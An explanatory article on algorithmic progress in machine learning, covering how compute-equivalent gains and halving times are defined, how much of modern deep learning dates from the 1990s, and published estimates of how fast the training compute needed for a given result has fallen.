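# The speed and spread of algorithmic progress in machine learning

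## What is algorithmic progress, and how can it be separated from more compute?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Machine learning systems have become much more capable since the 1990s, partly because developers use far more computation to build them and partly because developers have found better designs and training methods. Algorithmic progress is this improvement in designs and methods, measured by how much it reduces the computation needed for a given result.

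Two questions about algorithmic progress recur. The first is how fast methods improve. Some observers hold that machine learning still uses the algorithms of the 1990s, only at a larger scale, while others estimate that better methods cut the necessary computation several-fold each year. The second is how fast a new method reaches competitors, and whether a developer can stay ahead by keeping its methods secret. The questions are linked because the advantage from a secret method depends on how much computation it saves and how long rivals lack it. If a method needs only a third of the usual computation, a rival needs three times the hardware to match its owner until the rival learns or reinvents the method. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reasons this way in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he equates the theft of American laboratories'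 methods with a tenfold or larger increase in China's computing cluster.

### Training, loss and scaling laws

Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights make up most of the model's parameters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as repeatedly adjusting these weights using examples. A language model is trained on stretches of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

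The loss measures how inaccurate a model's predictions are, so lower is better. For language models it is usually cross-entropy, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one tenth has a loss of about 2.30. Loss is a poor guide to whether a model can do anything useful, so developers also compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks.

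Before training begins, developers choose an architecture and an optimizer. The architecture is the arrangement of the units and the operations they perform. The optimizer is the rule that turns the measured error into a change in each weight. Two architectures matter most for the history of language models.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. It reads text one token at a time and updates a memory, which is a list of numbers, at every step. In the now standard form, trainable switches called gates control how much of the old memory stays, how much of the new token enters it and how much passes on to the output. The gates addressed a weakness of earlier networks of this type, in which the training signal faded over long sequences. But each step cannot begin until the previous one has finished, which wastes much of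 the capacity of chips built for parallel work. The network also has to fit everything it retains from the earlier text into a memory of fixed size.

The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, replaces the running memory with an operation called attention. For each token, the network scores the relevance of the other tokens it can access, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and combines the information at those positions in those proportions. It can therefore use information directly from a word hundreds of positions earlier. During training, the network can process all positions of a text at once, which suits parallel hardware, though the number of comparisons in the basic version grows with the square of the text's length. Most leading general-purpose models now use this architecture.

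Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. If developers keep the method fixed and raise the training compute, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve, and researchers call such a regularity a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

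L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, since text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors due to the finite model and the finite data, which shrink as N and D grow, respectively. Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, so training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

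### The compute-equivalent gain

A new model usually has both more training compute and a newer method than its predecessor, so comparing the two models does not show how much each change contributed. Commercial incentives make the contributions harder to separate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that companies put what they save through better methods into smarter models rather than cheaper ones (Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, January 2025). Models that combine last year's method with this year's scale are therefore rare.

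Researchers can separate algorithmic progress from added compute by holding the result constant and measuring how much compute it takes to reach it. Computer scientists do something similar for classical problems such as sorting, where they can count the operations needed for a list of a given length. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown applied the idea to neural networks at OpenAI in 2020. They noted that machine learning has no equally clear measure of a task's difficulty, so they fixed a level of performance instead.

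Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give the procedure in a form that applies to any improvement:

1. Train a model with the old method and training compute C, and record its performance.
2. Train a model with the new method and the same C, and record the better performance.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ with which the old method would reach that better performance.
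4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Suppose a new training method needs 10^21 FLOP to reach the performance that the old one reached with 3 × 10^21. The gain is then a factor of 3. Both methods have to be near their best for the compute they use, because a badly tuned old model would make the gain look too large. The old method must also be able to reach the same performance with enough compute. When running the old method at the larger scale is too expensive, researchers can estimate the gain by extrapolating a scaling law, or they can set a lower bound. For example, if a model trained with the new method beats one trained with the old method on five times as much compute, the gain is more than 5.

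Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference method. In the example, 10^21 FLOP with the new recipe amounts to 3 × 10^21 FLOP of effective compute. Hernandez and Brown compared the adjustment to inflation, because a FLOP achieved more in 2019 than in 2012, much as a dollar's value changes from year to year. A figure for effective compute is meaningful only if the reference method is specified, just as inflation-adjusted prices need a base year.

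The two sources of improvement multiply. If the developer also raises training compute fourfold, effective compute rises to 4 × 3 = 12 times its starting value. To compare their contributions, we take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Log 4 is 56% of log 12, so by this measure 56% of the growth came from compute and 44% from the recipe.

That division assumes that the improvement is scale-invariant, meaning that its gain is 3 at every scale. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute, a scale-invariant improvement moves the whole curve to the left by a constant distance. A scale-dependent improvement changes the slope of the curve, so its gain varies with training compute. In the cases that have attracted most attention, the gain grows as compute increases.

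When the gain from a new method depends on scale, it can have two correct values, depending on which method is scaled to match the other. Anson Ho, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, asks in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) whether one should scale the old method up until it matches the new one, or scale the new method down until it matches the old. Suppose the gain is 3 when the new method uses 10^21 FLOP, and doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If both methods start with 10^23 FLOP, the old one would need 12 times as much compute to match the new one, but developers would have to cut the new one's compute by a factor of only a little under 7 to bring it down to the old one's level. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, add that the choice of reference method matters for the same reason: measured against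 an architecture that scales badly, a newer one can seem to improve year after year simply because training runs are getting larger.

The size of a gain also depends on how performance is measured. A compute-equivalent gain of 5 on an arithmetic benchmark may come from teaching the model to use a calculator, which would not improve its translations, whereas five times the training compute tends to help across tasks. Ho also points to work on image recognition in which the estimated speed of progress differed by about a factor of ten depending on the accuracy level the analysts chose. A compute-equivalent gain therefore applies to a particular result, scale and reference method, even when authors quote only the number.

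A change can reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance without reducing the FLOP required. In Amodei's illustration, a twofold "compute multiplier" cuts the cost of scoring 40% on a coding task from $10 million to $5 million. The ideas behind such multipliers may include ways to run a model more efficiently on its chips. Code that keeps the chips busier saves money and time but does not change the number of operations, so it does not count as algorithmic progress on the FLOP-based definition.

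### Halving times and yearly factors

Authors state the speed of progress in several units. The halving time is the time in which the training compute needed for a fixed result falls by half. It equals the doubling time of effective compute at constant training compute. If the halving time is h months, the yearly factor is

f = 2^(12/h)

and in the other direction h = 12 × log 2 / log f. A halving time of 8 months gives 2^(12/8) = 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times a year, which means that after twelve months the same result takes about 35% of the original compute. Some writers prefer orders of magnitude ("OOMs"), or powers of ten, which are the base-10 logarithm of the factor.

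| Halving time | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 | 0.15 | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 2 | 0.30 | 32 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 0.45 | 181 |
| 6 months | 4 | 0.60 | 1,024 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1.0 | 100,000 |

The last column is a reason for caution with yearly rates, because small differences between them compound. Over five years, yearly factors of 2.8 and 4 produce totals that differ more than fivefold.

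Compute is proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the amount of data (D), so the rates at which better methods reduce each one add together. Ho and colleagues therefore calculate the halving time for compute as 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D), where T_N and T_D are the halving times for the parameters and data needed to reach a given result. If better methods halved the parameters needed every 12 months and the data needed every 24 months, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

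The same arithmetic can estimate the value of keeping methods secret. If methods improve by a factor f each year and a rival's methods are m months behind, the leader's advantage is equivalent to having f^(m/12) times as much compute. At a factor of 3 a year, a six-month lead is equivalent to about 1.7 times the compute, and a two-year lead to 9 times. This is only a first approximation, because it assumes steady progress and a rival that is equally far behind in every method.

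### Three meanings of "algorithm"

Much of the disagreement about whether the algorithms have changed comes from the word itself.

In its narrowest sense the algorithm is the core learning rule, the procedure that a training run repeats many thousands of times. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network and calculates the loss. Backpropagation, which is the chain rule of calculus worked backwards from the output layer to the input, then finds how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

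new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

where η sets the size of the step. Modern optimizers adjust the step for each weight and smooth it over time, but they still start from this slope.

More broadly, the algorithm is the whole training recipe, including the architecture, the optimizer, the schedule of step sizes, the regularization (measures against overfitting), and the split of compute between model size and data. This is the sense that fits "algorithmic progress". The recipe can improve without any new operation. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data, and the remedy was to divide the same compute, 6ND, differently between model size N and data D. The recipe can also improve while the learning rule stays the same. Ho and colleagues recount how Andrej Karpathy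 reconstructed a 1989 handwriting-recognition network in 2022. The 1989 network already learned by backpropagation, and Karpathy kept it at its original size, but he cut the error rate by 60% by updating the loss function, the optimizer and the regularization.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) includes architectures and optimizers in a category called the "core learning algorithm". Despite its name, this category is closer to the recipe than to the learning rule. Byrnes separates it from four other things that people lump together as algorithmic progress: techniques that make long inputs practical, engineering for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as training on human feedback that are hard to express as an efficiency figure.

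In its broadest sense, "algorithmic progress" covers every improvement that more compute doesn't explain, including improvements from better training data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page tracks the combined effect of algorithms, data quality and training techniques, which it says is often called algorithmic progress. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), acknowledges that this name is probably a misnomer and calls the combination "software progress". Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, wants forecasters to model compute, algorithms and data separately, as Bengio and colleagues do. The narrower definition is better, if only because a developer who copies a rival's algorithms does not also get the rival's data.

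The boundary between recipe and data is still not sharp. A reader commenting on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argued that synthetic (computer-generated) data should count as an algorithmic improvement, since better algorithms produce it. The argument is convincing for the reader's example, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned from games against itself. It is weaker for distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Analysts normally count only the compute used to train the student, so the student looks extraordinarily efficient, although part of its ability comes from the compute used to train the teacher. Ho also observes that distillation lets developers reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but does not let the developer of the strongest model reach a higher level with the same training compute, as an ordinary gain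 in effective compute should.

The core learning rule has stayed largely the same since the 1990s, apart from refinements to the update step, but the training recipe and the data have changed. The transformer has replaced the LSTM, and the optimizer, the schedules, and the balance of model size to data are all different. Someone who says the algorithms are thirty years old and someone who says they improve several-fold a year may both be right, because they may be talking about different things.

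## How much of today's machine learning was known in the 1990s?

Most of the basic ideas in today's models were published before 2000, but most of the methods for reliably training very deep networks came after 2010. People who say machine learning still uses the algorithms of the 1990s, including some who helped invent them, are therefore partly right.

François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, discussed this history in the opening chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (first edition, 2017). Chollet wrote that researchers already understood the two key ideas of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) for computer vision in 1989. These were convolutional networks and backpropagation. The LSTM, Chollet added, had barely changed since 1997. Chollet argued that deep learning took off only after 2012 because the real bottlenecks in the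 1990s and 2000s were data and hardware. Ordinary processors became about 5,000 times faster between 1990 and 2010. Makers of graphics processors (GPUs) built still faster parallel chips for video games, and the internet supplied pictures and text in quantities that nobody could have collected before.

A few pages later, however, Chollet adds that until the late 2000s researchers also lacked a reliable way to train very deep networks, and he lists the improvements that made this possible. The third edition (2025) gives methods more prominence. Its first chapter no longer includes the passage about 1989 and 1997, and its *Conclusion* puts "incremental algorithmic innovations" first among the causes of deep learning's success, with the transformer as a major breakthrough. Yet the same chapter still says that all one needs is a large enough model, trained by gradient descent on enough examples.

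Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation, has explained several times why the method disappointed researchers at first. His January 2015 slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, give four reasons: labeled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong type of non-linearity, the function that turns a unit's total input into its output. *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, an earlier set of course slides by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, also cites poor methods, but it describes computers as thousands of times too slow and datasets as hundreds of times too small. The hardware figures differ a thousandfold, so neither is a measurement.

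The turning point came in 2012, when a network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its error rate was 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. *Deep Learning for AI*, by Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, says the network had a few novelties but was basically a convolutional network of the kind LeCun's group had been developing for years. The paper attributes the victory mainly to a set of more than a million labeled images and to efficient use of GPUs.

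Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is often cited on the same side. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of research that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they build in human knowledge, which helps for a while. But this argument is about which methods win, and it gives no reason to think that methods have stopped changing. If some methods make better use of extra compute than others, finding them is algorithmic progress. The transformer may be an example, since its advantage over the LSTM appears to grow with scale.

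### What the 1980s and 1990s supplied

Backpropagation was already old in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a convincing demonstration of it. In the lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton traces it to a linear version by the control theorists Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho in the late 1960s and to Paul Werbos's 1974 thesis. Developers of all leading language models still compute gradients (the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights) this way. They now average the gradient over large batches of examples, spread the work over thousands of chips, and use a more elaborate optimizer.

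A convolutional network applies the same small feature detector at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a vertical stroke looks like in each corner. Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron had this structure in 1980 (Finn and Anari, *Deep Learning*, lecture slides, 2020). LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained such a network with backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Convolution remains common in image models, though the networks are much deeper. Most language models use little or no convolution, but transformers similarly apply the same weights to every token in a text.

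In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton proposed the mixture of experts, which consists of several small networks and a gating network that decides how much each should contribute for a given input. Their design ran every expert on every input. Many of the largest current models use a modified version. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google placed the experts inside one layer of a larger network and ran only the few that the gate ranked highest, so a model can have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token.

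Jürgen Schmidhuber's fast weights, from 1991 and 1992, come closest to anticipating the transformer. One network learns to write into the weights of another while it reads a sequence, so that those weights serve as a short-term memory. In modern notation, the writing network turns each input into a key k and a value v, which are lists of numbers, and adds their product to the memory:

W_t = W_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

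To read the memory at step t, the network multiplies it by a query q_t. The result is the sum of all the values stored so far, each weighted by the match between its key and the query:

output = Σ v_i (k_i · q_t)

This is attention without one step. A standard transformer replaces each match k_i · q_t with exp(k_i · q_t) and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. This step prevents the network from compressing the past into a table of fixed size, so the transformer has to keep every earlier key and value. That takes more memory and computation but lets it retrieve details more accurately. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber worked out the correspondence in 2021, long after the transformer had succeeded. Some recent models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025), use refined versions of the fixed-size memory in most of their layers and standard attention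 in the rest.

REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, trains a network by reward when nobody can supply the correct answer. The network produces an answer at random from its own probabilities, receives a reward r, and changes its weights by

η (r − b) × (slope of the log-probability of that answer)

where η is the step size and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. Answers that score above the baseline become more likely and those below it less likely. Developers use the same principle today when they train language models on human preferences or on problems with checkable answers. They have added limits on the size of each update, better baselines and, above all, a different starting point. A network with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof to reward, whereas a pretrained language model sometimes does.

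Chollet is not quite right that the LSTM barely changed after 1997. The original network had no gate for forgetting. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added one around 2000, and it became part of the standard design. Leading language models no longer use the LSTM, but they keep its central idea. The 1997 network updated its memory by adding to it, so the training signal could travel back over many steps without fading. Modern networks use addition in the same way to carry the signal through many layers.

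### What came later

Machine learning in the 1990s mainly lacked a reliable way to train networks with many layers. Backpropagation carries an error signal back from the output, multiplying it at each layer by the connecting weights and by the slope of each unit's response. The logistic unit, a common choice in the 1980s, has a slope of at most 1/4, so over ten layers the slopes can shrink the signal by a factor of 4^10, or about a million, unless large weights compensate. The layers nearest the input then hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter described this problem, called the vanishing gradient, in 1991, but general remedies for deep networks took about twenty more years.

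The rectified linear unit is the simplest remedy. It outputs max(0, x), so its slope is exactly 1 whenever its input is positive. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call its success a pleasant surprise, since it made deep networks easy to train without elaborate preparation. Better initialization scales the random starting weights according to the number of inputs, which keeps signals from shrinking or growing too much as they pass through the layers. A residual connection makes a layer compute x + F(x) instead of F(x). The layer's slope is then 1 plus the slope of F, so the error signal can pass back through the layer even if F contributes little.

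| Method | Year | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled initialization | 2010 | Keeps signals at a similar size from layer to layer |
| Rectified units in deep networks | 2010–2011 | Let the error signal through active units unchanged |
| Attention for translation | 2014 | Lets a network choose which input words to use at each step |
| Adam | 2014 | Adapts the step size for each weight to the recent size of its gradient |
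| Batch and layer normalization | 2015, 2016 | Rescale the values inside a network during training |
| Residual connections | 2015 | Add each layer's input to its output |
| Transformer | 2017 | Builds the whole network around attention |
| Deep learning from human preferences | 2017 | Turns people's comparisons into a reward for training |
| Scaling laws for language models | 2020 | Predict the loss from model size, data and compute |

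Nearly every entry has earlier precedents. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton point out that some earlier networks already used rectified units, and that multiplicative gating, a relative of attention, is an old idea. In 1993, Corinna Cortes and colleagues at Bell Labs were fitting power laws to classifiers' error rates to predict from small training runs which classifier would do best on a large dataset. Using neural networks to predict the next word dates from about 2000, when Bengio and colleagues presented *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*. The list of precedents could be extended almost indefinitely, but they are weak evidence of how much the later versions improved results. Measuring that improvement requires varying compute and method separately.

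### An old method on new hardware

*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010), by a Swiss group that included Schmidhuber, tested how well the old learning rule would do with more computing power. It used the plainest design available, a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer and nothing in the structure reflects that the input is an image. The task was MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing.

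They trained five networks with two to nine hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and 1.3 to 12.1 million weights. They used backpropagation one example at a time, without momentum, an old refinement that smooths successive steps. The units had an S-shaped response that LeCun had recommended in 1998. During training, only the step size of the learning rule changed, shrinking from 10^−3 to 10^−6. They ran the training on a single graphics card, and before each pass through the data a program slightly rotated, stretched and warped every digit.

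The best network had five hidden layers and misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%. The previous records were 0.39% and 0.40%, both from more complex methods. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", although they expected future methods to combine the two.

Their figures also indicate how long the same experiment would have taken in the 1990s. The best run took 114.5 hours on a graphics card that performed the training calculations 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. Without the card it would have taken about 4,600 hours, or more than six months. Processor cores in the 1990s were at least 20 times slower still, so the run would have lasted over ten years. Even the smallest of the five networks, which reached 0.49% in 23.4 hours, would have needed about two years. Researchers in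 the 1990s had been unable to try large plain networks on this task, so nobody had shown that such networks fail at it.

This is good evidence that backpropagation could do far more than its users had seen, but several details weaken the broader conclusion about algorithms. The warped images were essential, since a network with 12 million weights could otherwise have memorized 60,000 digits. The elastic part of the warping dates from 2003, and the experiment included no run without it. The best network made only four fewer errors than the previous record holder. Added depth also stopped helping, as the network with nine hidden layers had an error rate of 0.44%, worse than a smaller one with four. One would expect this if gradients were fading, but a single run cannot establish the cause.

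MNIST was also too easy to separate good methods from better ones. A year later the same group built GPU versions of convolutional networks, whose design includes built-in assumptions about images. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported an error rate of 0.35% on MNIST, exactly the same as the plain network's. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small color photographs, the convolutional networks set a record with an error rate of 19.51%. Success on MNIST's centered gray digits does not imply that a plain network could have matched that result on CIFAR-10.

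### New methods on an old network

Karpathy's 2022 reconstruction of LeCun's 1989 digit reader tests how much modern methods could have achieved with the small network and dataset of that time. The network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on a laptop in Karpathy's version.

The original images appear to be lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to the same size and drew the same numbers of training and test examples. The rebuilt network had an error rate of 4.09% on 2,007 test digits, against 5.0% in the original paper. He then added modern methods one after another.

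| Cumulative change | Test error |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network, 23 passes through the data | 4.09% |
| Cross-entropy loss in place of squared error | 4.38% |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a falling step size | 3.59% |
| Random shifts of the images by up to one pixel, 60 passes | 2.19% |
| Dropout and rectified units, 80 passes | 1.59% |

Modern loss functions and optimizers made the network fit its training images perfectly, but they did much less for its accuracy on new ones. The largest improvement came from shifting the images, which gets more out of the same data. The next largest came from dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Replacing the old S-shaped units with rectified ones made no substantial difference by itself in a network this shallow, where gradients have few layers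 in which to fade. Together these changes cut errors by 60% without any new images.

Karpathy also trained the 1989 method on 50,000 images, seven times as many as before, and the error rate fell from 4.09% to 2.74%. Adding the modern methods lowered it to 1.25%. On this task, the modern methods alone reduced error more than the extra data alone, and the two together reduced it most.

The runs used different amounts of compute, and the difference strengthens the case for the modern methods. The original recipe processed about 168,000 examples. The new recipe made 80 passes over the same small dataset, or about 583,000 examples, 3.5 times as many as the original. Karpathy's run with the old method and more data made 100 passes over 50,000 images, 30 times as many examples as the original. The new recipe beat that run with less than an eighth of the compute and a seventh of the images. This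 does not give a clean compute-equivalent gain, because the old method might have used the extra compute better in a larger network. Karpathy also judged each change by its score on the test images, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

The experiment was too small to show the value of other inventions. Karpathy left out residual connections and normalization, which matter mainly in much larger networks, and a miniature transformer that was about the same size and needed about as much computation could not match the convolutional network. Someone who took the transformer back to 1989 would have found it worse on the machines of the day. Karpathy thought that a time traveler with all the modern tricks would soon have needed a bigger computer to make further improvements. The experiment does not support the idea that better methods alone could have produced modern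 performance in 1989.

### Was an idea known if nobody could train it?

By the 1990s, researchers had written down backpropagation, the learning rule used today, and many of the other components of modern machine learning. Much less was known in the sense that a competent researcher had good reason to rely on it, even about backpropagation.

By Hinton's account, he, Rumelhart and Williams reinvented backpropagation in 1981, tried it on one problem, and abandoned it because it did not work very well. Hinton returned to it in 1985 and found that it worked. In 1995 two Bell Labs researchers still disagreed about its prospects. Larry Jackel, who led a research department there, bet Vladimir Vapnik that by 2000 people would understand theoretically why large networks trained with backpropagation worked well. Vapnik, the leading proponent of a rival method called the support vector machine, bet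 that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both men lost their bets. In Hinton's view, backpropagation was held back because computers and datasets were too small.

A list of 1990s ideas that survive in current models also has the benefit of hindsight, because part of the progress since then has been finding out which old ideas to keep. Researchers at the time had to choose among many more, and most serious machine-learning researchers chose support vector machines, which gave repeatable results and had a better theory. Some later methods did not last either. Training a deep network one layer at a time, a technique from 2006, helped revive interest in neural networks, but researchers dropped it once rectified units and better initialization made it unnecessary.

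That discovery required computing power. Chollet argues that because experiments guide machine learning more than theory does, algorithmic advances become possible only when researchers have the data and hardware to try new ideas or scale up old ones. The timing is consistent with his argument, since Nvidia made its graphics cards much easier to program in 2007 and most of the remedies for the vanishing gradient followed between 2010 and 2015. But the timing doesn't prove it, because the field also gained money and people in the same period. According to Chollet, the number of people working on deep learning grew from a few hundred to tens of thousands in five years. A field that large would probably have found some of these remedies even on slower machines.

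For measuring progress, the date when developers can use an invention matters more than the date it was invented. The mixture of experts dates from 1991, before large language models existed, and it now saves them a good deal of compute. A compute-equivalent gain includes that saving when the idea enters the training recipe, however old the idea is. But the measure does not show how much of the saving is due to the faster computers on which developers learned that the idea worked, so it does not fully separate the causal effects of compute and algorithms.

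## How fast has the compute needed for a given result fallen?

Most published estimates imply that the training compute a language model needs for a given result falls by a factor of about 2.5 to 20 each year. Nearly all of these estimates come from records of models built for other purposes, rather than from experiments. They therefore measure software progress, including better data, and have wide error ranges.

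### Before deep learning

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Katja Grace, 2013) found that gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware in logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimization and machine learning. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, as in a common version of Moore's law, the gains from algorithms were roughly a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year.

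The rate of progress varied a good deal between fields. For four decades, chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, and hardware probably accounted for half of that. Solvers for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, improved by only 5 to 15% a year in competitions. Some programs for mixed integer programming, a kind of optimization used in planning and scheduling, doubled in speed every year on the same hardware.

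Grace warned that the optimization figures were probably too optimistic, because people had singled out that field after seeing its speedups. A later comparison, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that better algorithms made mixed integer solvers about 50 times faster between 2001 and 2020, or only about 1.2 times faster each year. That figure leaves out the many problems that the older solvers could not finish, so it is biased too.

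For machine learning, Grace had only accuracy figures, which do not give a halving time for compute. The yearly gains in accuracy were shrinking. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the overall range of 50 to 100% with "low confidence" and adds that machine learning had progressed faster by 2017.

### Image recognition

In a 2020 OpenAI study, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 popular open-source image classifiers to find the least training compute needed to match AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. By 2019, the compute needed had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI gives the corresponding halving time as 16 months, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

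The result depends heavily on the choice of AlexNet as the target. The new designs would have saved less compute if the target had been easier, because the old ones could have reached it with a modest amount of extra compute. If the target had been much harder, the old designs might not have reached it with any amount of compute, and all of the progress would have seemed to come from better methods.

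In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a formula based on scaling laws to about a hundred image models of different dates and sizes, so they did not have to choose a single target. They estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved every 9 months (95% interval: 4 to 25 months), a 2.5-fold fall each year. The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the two results are compatible. They attributed about 45% of the progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data.

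### Fitting a scaling law to 231 language models

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They gathered more than 400 models with results on three standard test texts, two of them taken from Wikipedia. For 231 of these, dating from 2012 to 2023, they had the necessary test result, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. The test result was the perplexity, e^L, where L is the loss.

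They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let both of its error terms shrink with the calendar:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

As before, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference date. The new constants a and b describe how fast the loss falls over time when N and D stay the same. In effect, when models from different years have similar sizes and amounts of training data, the formula treats the difference in their loss as the result of better methods. The preferred version omits E, the irreducible loss, because the data gave a poor estimate of it and including it hardly changed the halving time.

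The calculation then has three steps:

1. Fit the constants to the data. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit.
2. Convert the constants into halving times. The data needed for a given loss halves every (β/b) × ln 2 years, and the number of parameters needed halves every (α/a) × ln 2 years.
3. Combine the two into one halving time for compute.

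The fitted values were α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. The data requirement therefore halved about every 9 months, but the parameter requirement only about every 12 years. Together, these mean that the compute requirement halved in a little under 9 months. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit on many random resamplings of the data, the median halving time was 8.4 months, which means the compute requirement fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

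The estimate of the overall rate is more reliable than the estimates of its two parts, a and b. The intervals for a and b both include zero, and in the resampled fits one tended to rise when the other fell. Epoch AI also reports that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from data to parameters, while the overall rate changed much less.

Published error ranges for this result differ. The preprint gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time, which Epoch AI rounds to 5 to 14 in its summary. Pooling the ten best versions of the formula gives a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. According to Epoch AI, a later calculation on updated data left the central estimate at roughly 3 times a year but widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times, which means halving times from about 2 to about 20 months. The wider interval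 is a better guide than the preprint's, which assumes that the preferred formula is correct.

Even so, algorithms contributed less than compute. Ho and colleagues calculated that better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 58% of the growth in effective compute came from compute itself.

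"Algorithmic progress in language models" divides up the improvement in perplexity with Shapley values, a technique from game theory. The technique averages each change's contribution over every possible order of adding the changes. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, larger models and more data accounted for 81% of the improvement and better efficiency for 19%. Across all the comparisons, the estimated share from scaling was 60 to 95%.

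The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues found no gain even half as large in their data. Some of the measured progress may also come from longer contexts, which let a model use more of the earlier text when it predicts a token. By their rough calculation, longer contexts lowered the loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. They regard longer contexts as partly an algorithmic achievement, but their formula cannot separate the effect of longer contexts from that of other algorithmic progress.

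### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

A second method needs no scaling law. An analyst chooses a benchmark score and lists, in order of release, the models that reach it. The analyst keeps only those that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list, then plots the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The slope of the best-fitting line is the rate of progress.

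Ho and colleagues used a version of this method as a check. The halving time was 14.9 months for models about as good as Megatron-LM, a 2019 language model from Nvidia, but 5.9 months for models about as good as GPT-2. They preferred the scaling-law method because the rate depended so much on the reference model.

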